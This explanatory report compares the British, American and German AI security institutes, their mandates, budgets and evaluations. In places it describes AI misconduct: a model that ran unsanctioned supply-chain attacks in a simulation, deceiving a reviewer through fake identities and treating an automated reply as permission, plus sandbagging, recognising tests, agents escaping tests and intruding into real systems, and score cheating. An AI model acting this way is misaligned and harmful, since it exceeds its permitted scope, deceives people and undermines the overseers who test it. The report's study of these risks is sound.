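Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign could still do damage by talking to people the day before a vote, or repeatedly. But it would first have to get their attention, whereas these participants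 were paid to hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

An institute can also broaden its evaluations by using equipment it already has to study a different question. In September 2026, AISI used a simulated cyber environment to study whether models would attack targets outside their assigned task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

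Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the steps of the simulated attack. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The model then picked a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit it under. To win over the reviewer, it first sent harmless contributions and used other false accounts to post supportive comments. The reviewer accepted the malicious code.

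AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. GPT-6 Astra was the most likely both to ask for permission and to attack, and a single obedience score would not have shown this.

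In OpenAI's own evaluations, by contrast, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true, because an average over many situations may improve while behaviour gets worse in one of them, and AISI had used earlier incidents to choose which situations to examine. OpenAI acknowledged in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

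The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for a customer, because customers use a version with safeguards and would rarely supply a history of failed attacks. The comparison between models is more useful than the rate, but it could be skewed if the models noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, which AISI considered the main limitation, according to Help Net Security. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. If GPT-6 Astra notices simulations more often than its predecessors, that could explain some of the difference between them.

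### From separate results to a general warning

By 25 November 2026, AISI had not listed a second edition of *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The closest equivalent is a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the prime minister and published on 30 November. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter drew on three years of research into models' capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. In it, the leaders warned that using AI to develop the next generation of AI could greatly accelerate progress as early as 2027, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would keep more powerful systems under control.

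An institute that tested only one domain could hardly have written that letter, which needed evidence about both what models can do and how well people can restrain them. But even with its broad testing, AISI still relied on the developers for evidence about what happens inside their companies. Many of the letter's figures came from the developers' own assessments, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks. The leaders acknowledged that they did not know when or how much progress would accelerate, and that shortages of computing power or data might slow it.

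### Thin coverage and ageing tests

A broad programme can leave too little time for each domain, and shallow tests tend to make models look less capable than they are. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A team that covers five domains and skips this work will report the lower score, and its minister can't tell whether the model is weak or the testing was rushed. Even AISI, which has far more staff than most institutes, warned that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't retrain them and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

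Testing biology well takes a particularly large amount of time and many participants. Hong and colleagues scheduled almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time for their participants and recorded nine completions. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 500 to 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models. No institute could repeat such a trial for every release. It could run written tests on each model and join partners in a large trial every year or two, but the most informative evidence would always be about an older model.

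The written tests saturate just as cyber ranges do, and even an excellent score can't show whether a novice could use the answers. Conclusions become outdated as quickly. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, and a year later two models had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. AISI called even those perfect scores "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. An institute with five domains has five sets of tests to replace and may spend most of its time on maintenance.

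### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability as well as change its behaviour. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes too subtly for automatic monitors to detect. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no models reasoning about doing this unprompted, although in a few cases a model recognised the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed a model that deliberately underperformed without writing about it.

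If every domain's tests run on the same platform with the same telltale details, a model that recognises one test may recognise all of them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside an isolated environment on its research platform to see what it could learn. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A flaw in a shared platform's isolation would also affect every team at once. An institute that shares a platform should therefore vary the details a model can see and have outsiders test the isolation for flaws before its own agents can exploit them.

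### Findings without a user

The National Cyber Security Centre can turn AISI's cyber findings into advice, but no British agency has a comparable role for persuasion. An electoral authority can learn from Hackenburg and colleagues' paper that a fast, fact-heavy chatbot can be more persuasive than a world champion, but it may have no power over chatbots. Findings on self-replication have no obvious recipient outside AISI and the developers.

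For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government said it would use the Trends Report to inform policy and guide its work with developers, but didn't name a decision that depended on it. The results may still have had an effect, since much of what governments and companies do with them is confidential. Safeguard tests have the clearest use, because a developer can fix a jailbreak that the institute reports. Before an institute adds a domain, it should identify who could act on the results, or accept that it is funding early warning.

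Companies already provide some of the early warning. The security company Gray Swan publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker that compares models on 17 criteria, 12 of which it introduced with Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rate of cheating to get a better score ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In tests of hidden malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's models. Differences this large support testing for several things. But because companies already run such tests, a public institute would add less by running similar ones on released products than by testing unreleased models, testing with safeguards switched off, or using secret knowledge that a company lacks.

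### One deep domain on a common platform

An institute can compromise by building a platform that several domains could use and starting with a full team in only one. That team needs enough people to draw out a model's best performance, read the records of suspicious runs, replace tests that are no longer useful and work with whoever will use the results. For the other domains, one or two people provide minimum coverage by running published tests on new models and following other institutes' findings.

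In the invented example, the platform takes 18 staff-years for the first domain instead of 15, but a second domain then takes only 8 instead of 15. An institute that adds a second domain saves 4 staff-years compared with using two separate teams, while one that never does has used 3 more than it needed. The platform is therefore worth building if the chance of adding a second domain is above three in seven, or about 43%. An institute with a wide mandate and a secure budget for several years probably meets that threshold, while one with funding for a single year may not.

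The choice of first domain affects how much equipment the second team can reuse. Cyber and loss-of-control teams can share most of their equipment, as AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows, but a persuasion team would reuse much less because most of its work is with people. If two domains rank about equally as threats, the institute could reasonably start with the one whose equipment the next team will need.

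Platform engineers can also spend a year building for domains the institute never takes on, and ministers who have seen no findings may lose patience. The institute should begin with borrowed software, build what its first team needs, and generalise a tool only when a second team is about to use it. It should also decide in advance what would justify that second team. The trigger might be an open model that outperforms specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work, or an incident abroad in a domain where the institute has only one person following the literature. Without such triggers, the first team will keep making good cases for hiring more people with the same expertise.

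### Institutes too small for a platform

A staff of ten can't provide 18 staff-years in a year, and dividing them between a platform and a domain would probably produce a poor version of each. A small institute should leave out the platform and use the free tools to run one kind of test well. Preferably, this would be one that larger institutes are unlikely to run, such as a test of whether the safeguards on models used by its country's ministries still work in the national language. Question sets and tests of refusals are much safer to start with than tests of agents that can hack, because a mistake in isolating the model does less harm.

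A small institute can rely on partners for everything else. In May 2026, AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and in July, AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. A small institute could lend a specialist to such a joint test in return for the full results. It still needs people on its own staff who understand the methods well enough to explain to a health ministry why the success of nine novices can't settle whether AI helps people make viruses.

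## How the British and American institutes came to focus on security

The British and American institutes, which jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, both opened as safety institutes and removed "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025. The British institute dropped one subject, added another and kept the rest of its programme. The American institute changed more, and it changed again in 2026, when the White House took a larger part in deciding how the government examines new models.

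### Britain's early ties to the security services

British security officials advised the institute when it was still the Frontier AI Taskforce. By September 2023 the taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute, and Yoshua Bengio were also on the board.

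The taskforce's first research leaders were academics, including Yarin Gal of Oxford, who became research director. Its first partners had varied interests. ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether models could act on their own. Trail of Bits was a security company, the Center for AI Safety studied large-scale risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on giving the public a say in how technology develops.

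The opening list of risks was just as varied. One of its four areas, societal impacts, covered biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy. A reader of the founding paper in November 2023 could reasonably have expected the institute to study unfair hiring tools as well as hacking.

The British institute's links with the intelligence agencies became more formal in November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists it among the new laboratory's partners, along with GCHQ, the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, said the laboratory would assess the impact of AI on national security. The laboratory also planned to work with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada,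 Australia and New Zealand.

### What the new name changed in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, listed the risks he wanted the institute to concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

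He was mostly right. The institute kept its chair and continued its existing tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, kept the work on safeguards and autonomous systems and made manipulation a separate domain. The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

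The main loss was research on bias. The institute had reported some early tests for bias, but its first large set of results, in May 2024, did not cover it, so the work had barely begun when ministers ended it. Stopping therefore disrupted the institute little, but it also meant that Britain never found out what a well-staffed team could have learned about bias in frontier models.

The British institute continued to support work on loss of control after "safety" left its name, and research on making models safer grew. Three weeks after the renaming, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for researchers from a £5 million programme. The programme would fund research into misuse, the protection of critical systems, and controls that let people monitor and correct AI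 systems acting autonomously. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research.

### The October 2026 package

The next large change came from funding, after AI agents broke out of tests in summer 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) pointed to £115 million from the defence budget for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised that the institute would give evidence and technical help to officials deciding whether cyber rules should cover autonomous AI more clearly.

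Five weeks later the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Two pilots that used frontier models to search government systems had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses, and ministers planned to extend the pilots. The government would also consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. The NCSC and the institute would work out how to respond if AI agents caused a major incident, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

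The spending followed on 24 October. The items in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* add up to about £620 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens;
- £130 million for cyber defence;
- £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute;
- about £206 million for other purposes, including investment in British companies, a chip design academy and research on AI's economic effects.

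The first three items make up about two-thirds of the total, and the institute's own share is a little under a fifth. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the cyber money consists of £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in defence, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

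These sums are easy to count twice. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the package as part of the budget of 28 October. In December, 10 Downing Street said the budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but much of this was probably the same money. The £115 million from the defence budget may overlap with the biosecurity items too.

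The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. That work does not replace the AI Security Institute's tests of whether a model helps someone make a virus, so Britain will need both.

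OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million to the lab, mostly as credits for using their models. This funding could make a public body reluctant to criticise them. The risk is smaller for a lab that uses the models to make vaccines than for one that judges whether they are safe to release, which is a good reason to keep the two jobs in separate organisations.

Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw a pattern of the government setting up institutions outside its departments to study, monitor and exploit different aspects of AI. The NCSC leads on the Cyber Shield, the new lab will work on biological defence, and an AI Economics Institute will study jobs and growth. This leaves the AI Security Institute with the fairly clear job of measuring what models can do, researching how to make them safer, and advising the others.

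### Where the British institute stands now

According to Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the institute has more than a hundred technical experts and will have a significant role in developing international technical standards. It has more direct access to a prime minister than most research bodies of its size. Narayan, who speaks for it in Parliament, now has a seat at the cabinet table, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

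The British institute still has no legal power to obtain a model. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to give it that power without making it a regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee recommended a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

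Separating the institute from the regulator would protect the institute's working relationship with developers, who may speak more freely to scientists than to an inspector. But the regulator would need the institute's evidence to act, so companies would soon realise that anything they told the scientists could end up in an enforcement case. The separation would help only if the law specified what the institute must pass on.

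### The American institute's first mandate

The American institute, by contrast, began inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary technical standards and has long worked with companies it can't command. The institute's May 2024 strategy set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good practice, and to support the institutions and communities working on the problem. It reasoned that safety would lead people to trust AI and therefore adopt it, and that adoption would lead to further innovation.

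The American institute intended to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Like the British agreements, these were voluntary.

The turn towards security began before Donald Trump returned to office. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 set the testing deadlines described earlier and made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary safety testing. It assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. In November the institute set up a taskforce on national-security testing with the NSA and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The institute's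 strategy still included individual rights, but the tasks with deadlines and powerful partners were about weapons and cyberattacks.

### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he gave the centre a mandate mostly about national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

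Two of the centre's other duties were new. It was to assess foreign AI systems, including how widely people were adopting them and whether they contained backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control. It was also to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome, including some rules made by the institute's partners in the international network of safety testers it had helped found.

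The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, and asking the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. The change was greater than in Britain, where ministers dropped bias as a research subject but did not ask the institute to examine the politics of foreign models.

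The centre published its first large evaluation of foreign models that September. It compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and political content, and found the Chinese models weaker on most measures and much easier to misuse. These findings were useful to any government considering a cheap open model. But the centre's mandate also gave it a reason to want American models to do better. Such an evaluation can still be correct, and the best way to guard against bias is to publish enough of the method for people outside the United States to repeat the tests.

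Most of the frontier models that the British institute tests come from American companies, so it has studied foreign technology from the beginning without needing a special mandate. The American programme differs in its interest in rivals' technology.

### Testing before release in 2026

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) connects the order with the cyber risks of the newest models. By August the White House had discussed a framework for cyber evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic. It was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but did not plan to publish the details, according to a column in Semafor.

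The column also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the best American models and exempt cheaper ones. That would focus a small staff on the models most likely to have new abilities, but it would leave out the open models that catch up within months. The centre's separate work on Chinese models may fill part of this gap.

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build a new one, conduct a study with human volunteers or check a fix. The testing also helps only if the government can persuade a company to wait when the results are bad. Because the system is voluntary and the framework secret, outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or whether a company has ever refused one.

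On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, prevent them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls, and submit to outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw this as a move away from the June order and towards self-policing, though a company can both audit its own controls and submit a model to the government. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November, found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

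Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked in that story what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluators and hire outside ones. A government tester has secret knowledge of weapons, doesn't depend on the developer for income, and can compare companies. It needs enough money, staff and freedom to use these advantages.

### A second American change of name

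The centre changed its name again that autumn, this time to match new federal vocabulary, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On the day of the Accord, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changed no statute and that, for now, the two terms have the same legal meaning. In ordinary usage superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, so a foreign reader could easily mistake the American centre for a body that studies only hypothetical systems.

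The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which might be broader or narrower than the present definition of AI. If Congress adopted a new definition, American law could cover different systems.

### Who leads in Washington

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report to the president, until about the start of February 2027.

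According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers to study how to protect computer networks and critical infrastructure, how to deal with biological risks and other dual-use applications of AI, and how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them. These subjects are very close to the British institute's main threats. The Force will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. However, the Force is a committee of senior officials with a deadline, and its reported role does not include running tests.

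CAISI still has that role, but it is in poor condition. According to La Nación, the centre receives $10 million a year, the same amount as in 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Britain's October increase alone was about $160 million, or 16 years of the American centre's funding. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

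According to the same story, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources for this are two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. If the former officials are right, CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department but also answers to the president's staff.

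The centre still publishes some guidance. On 16 October, together with the NSA's security centre for AI and CISA, it released ten recommended practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the limits its operator set. The definition excludes actions that a hostile person tricks the agent into taking with hidden instructions, because the three agencies count those as instructed. They also advise companies to expect agents to find mistakes in the companies' security. American security policy now plainly includes loss of control, which a narrow reading of "security" would leave out.

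*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the Super Intelligence Force, but less than two weeks later CISA was working with the centre on the joint guidance. Technical cooperation seems to continue below the level at which the White House has reorganised policy.

On this evidence, Clayton's Force leads on policy, CAISSI is the government's public body for testing models and writing technical guidance, and the NSA is the centre's most prominent intelligence partner. This arrangement is less settled than Britain's. The White House has released few details about the Force, and the reported informal line to the president's staff makes it harder to tell who decides what the centre tests. The arrangement may also change again after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026),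 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that incoming committee leaders were promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry.

### The two institutes compared

The table describes both bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| | British AI Security Institute | American centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure what advanced models can do, work with developers on security and alignment, advise ministers | Test models for national-security risks, write voluntary guidance, assess foreign AI, support American innovation |
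| Lead threats | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; guidance on loss of control since October 2026 |
| Place in government | No statutory powers; the AI minister speaks for it from the Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, under NIST; reportedly also answers informally to the White House |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, before the October increase | $10 million |
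| Intelligence and cyber agencies | NCSC; GCHQ through a shared laboratory | NSA and CISA |
| Model access | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary; the government asks for top models 30 days before release |
| Publication | Regular test results, with little detail on biology and chemistry | Guidance; public reports on AI systems had stopped by August 2026 |
| Foreign models | Most models it tests are foreign; no special mandate | Explicit duty since 2025, with most attention on China |
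| Making models safer | Its own research on safeguards, control and alignment, and grants to others | Mainly standards and recommended practices |

Some of the contrast comes from the different sizes of the two governments. The NSA and the Energy Department can do classified testing that a British institute might have to do itself or with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ten million dollars therefore understates what Washington spends on examining AI, but not how much of that work the public can see, because readers can't check classified results.

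### What critics think the institutes lost

Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, objects that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The choice of leaders supports his objection, because an intelligence director and a Pentagon official are likely to ask about hackers and hostile states before they ask whether a model rejects job applicants unfairly. But Hindustan Times lists civil liberties among the subjects of the Force's report, and one of the reported vice chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, so these risks remain on the agenda.

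For Britain, the objection is strong in principle but matters less in practice, because other regulators are responsible for discrimination and the institute had done little on bias before ministers ruled it out. A government that removes bias from its institute's mandate could still lend those regulators a few testers, which would take few resources and leave the institute's priorities unchanged.

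Critics also worry about secrecy. In the Semafor column, Reed Albergotti notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that hiding the whole process doesn't inspire confidence. He nevertheless thought the secrecy partly justified. In his view, the tests can't certify a model as safe anyway, and their real value is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private.

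That argument justifies hiding some things but not everything. The British institute still publishes completion rates for its cyber tests, and the American centre published its comparison of DeepSeek's models in 2025. The American silence of 2026 is therefore a choice that a focus on security did not require.

The most serious worry is that politicians could change or suppress findings. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might lead officials to soften results in deference to the technology industry. They did not cite any altered findings, and an informal reporting line doesn't prove interference. But a centre with no permanent head, a small budget and no regular publications would struggle to resist political pressure, and outsiders would have trouble noticing any interference.

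Britain has some of these weaknesses too, though fewer. Its institute is also close to the head of government, and Burnham used its warnings to support his diplomatic campaign. Kyle removed bias and free speech from its work with an announcement at a conference, and a later minister could remove loss of control the same way. The institute's regular publications provide some protection, because readers would notice if a series of results stopped.

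### What defenders think they gained

Kyle argued that the new British name made the institute's focus "clearer than ever". A clear purpose helps a research body refuse requests that would spread its staff too thinly, and lets ministers explain in a sentence why they pay for it. However, the British institute uses "security" broadly, for work ranging from hacking to people's dependence on AI. Its focus became clearer mainly because it named the subjects it would not study.

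There is a better case, at least in Britain, that the focus on security helped the institute keep cross-party support. A Conservative government founded the institute, and a Labour government renamed it, kept its chair and greatly increased its budget. The MPs who called for new legislation wanted to build on its expertise. Both parties can endorse national security as a purpose, while work on bias and free speech would have drawn the institute into disputes between them. Yet the institute was also producing results ministers found useful, so it might have kept its support under the old name.

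In the United States, the security mandate may have saved the institute from closure. The Trump administration revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office but kept the institute, which had grown out of that order. Its budget hasn't grown since, and it has lost two directors in a year. Some people quoted by the Associated Press hope that moving closer to Trump will bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees a use for a competent government tester. But a company may prefer a friendly, voluntary examiner to a regulator, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the institute is effective.

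Access to classified knowledge is the advantage of a security focus that would be hardest to get any other way. Intelligence agencies hold secrets about weapons, and they know which methods hostile states use and which defences have failed. They are more likely to share this with a body that has cleared staff, secure rooms and a security mandate than with one that also runs public consultations on fairness. But both governments had begun to build these connections before they renamed their institutes, through GCHQ's place on the British advisory board and the American memorandum of 2024. A new institute can therefore seek the same access while working on a wider range of risks, if it handles secret material separately from the rest of its work.

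## Germany's choice between a cyber mandate and a wider one

Germany signed the Seoul statement on AI safety institutes in May 2024 but did not found an institute for the next two years. Its government acted only after the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so it can draw on three years of British and American experience in choosing a focus. By the end of August it had opened a small first version of the institute and promised a wider one, but had not specified the wider institute's scope.

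### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic's model Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in some programs for decades, and the German government had no access to it at first, according to a dpa report in the Rhein-Zeitung. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber agency, said it was in contact with Anthropic. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

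On 7 May the KI Bundesverband, an association of more than 600 AI companies, wrote to members of parliament, the chancellery and several ministries (Lobbyregister, 2026). In the letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026) cited the British test in which Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network. They warned that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable knowledge of what they could do.

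A month later, on 8 June, the National Security Council, a body of ministers and security officials chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to set up an institute. Its scope was unclear from the first day. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* describes the goal as assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, and Pralle and colleagues also read the decision as mainly about cyber. But the dpa report described a second subject, the safety of AI products, with the example of a system that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film.

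Founding an institute wouldn't oblige Anthropic to provide a model, so Germany's lack of access to Mythos is a weaker reason for one than it may seem. In late October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the BSI was still in discussions with the company and had run no tests of its own, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two government answers to parliament.

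A year before Mythos, Fox and Leicht of KIRA, a German think tank on AI risks, made a better argument in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (2025). They argued that without its own experts, Germany would have to trust Britain or the United States to share important findings in time. Foreign institutes would also want to know that somebody in the German government could judge what they sent. This argument applies to every threat, so it supports having an institute but not a cyber mandate in particular.

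### Two agencies for two kinds of safety

On 31 August the interior and digital ministries announced that the institute had started work in Berlin under the name AISI Deutschland. It is a virtual institution for now, relying on two existing agencies. The BSI is responsible for security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates networks such as telecommunications and electricity, is responsible for safety.

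According to dpa-AFX, the BSI will study how to protect an AI system and its data from attack and misuse, while BNetzA will study unintended faults, such as a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late or a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray. Unlike frontier models, both examples are single-purpose products in fields where independent testing is well established. If BNetzA took them as a guide, its half of the institute could spend most of its time on product safety and very little on models like Mythos.

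The government plans to add subjects and capacity in a second phase. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute will then evaluate the opportunities as well as the risks of advanced models, and pass security findings to companies and civil society. The announcement did not define the limits of this wider mandate.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit either half of the German arrangement. Nobody had attacked OpenAI's models or misused them to harm Hugging Face, so the case falls outside the BSI's half as dpa-AFX describes it. It fits BNetzA's half better because the intrusion was unintended, but investigating it requires people who understand how hackers move through a network. dpa-AFX acknowledged that the line between the two is not always clear, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had entered real companies'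 systems during tests.

The BSI examined the Hugging Face case, according to mobiFlip. A cyber agency can trace such a break-in, but finding out why the agents left their task requires the developer's records. If BNetzA took on that part, two agencies with different legal powers would ask OpenAI for overlapping material. A joint team for AI agents, with one person in charge of each incident, would be simpler.

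The institute will need such a team for its own tests too. Wählisch recounts that in the British institute's own most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Staff had deliberately given it internet access and were not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends that the German institute monitor its agents continuously, restrict their outside access and have independent reviewers examine serious incidents. Under the present division, it is unclear whether the BSI or BNetzA would be responsible for containing an agent they were testing together.

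Using a model to design a pathogen is misuse, so such a case would go to the BSI, but a cyber agency is unlikely to employ virologists. Pralle and colleagues also want the institute to cover specialised models that could help someone design a pathogen, such as those trained on genomes, and neither host is an obvious fit for that work.

### What companies and researchers want

The fullest proposal comes from Bitkom, a digital industry association with more than 2,300 member companies. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* calls for an institute that does research and regularly reports to ministries on what frontier models can do. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on four threats: offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. The institute would have no regulatory powers and would leave labour law, consumer protection,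 data protection and AI ethics to others. It also would not work on German competitiveness or data centres.

Bitkom's four threats are the ones the EU code requires companies to assess, so the EU AI Office already supervises much of this area. Pralle and colleagues answer that the office deals with risks to the EU market, while each member state is still responsible for its own national security.

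The KI Bundesverband's letter focuses much more on defence. Rothe and colleagues asked for European AI tools that detect, analyse and repel attacks, and for the BSI to include AI models in its standard security guidance. They also wanted a national task force of experts from business, science and the security agencies, working to a tight schedule. A task force could start quickly, but if it disbanded after its project, nobody would be left to repeat the tests on later models. The association's members might also sell the tools it asked the state to support.

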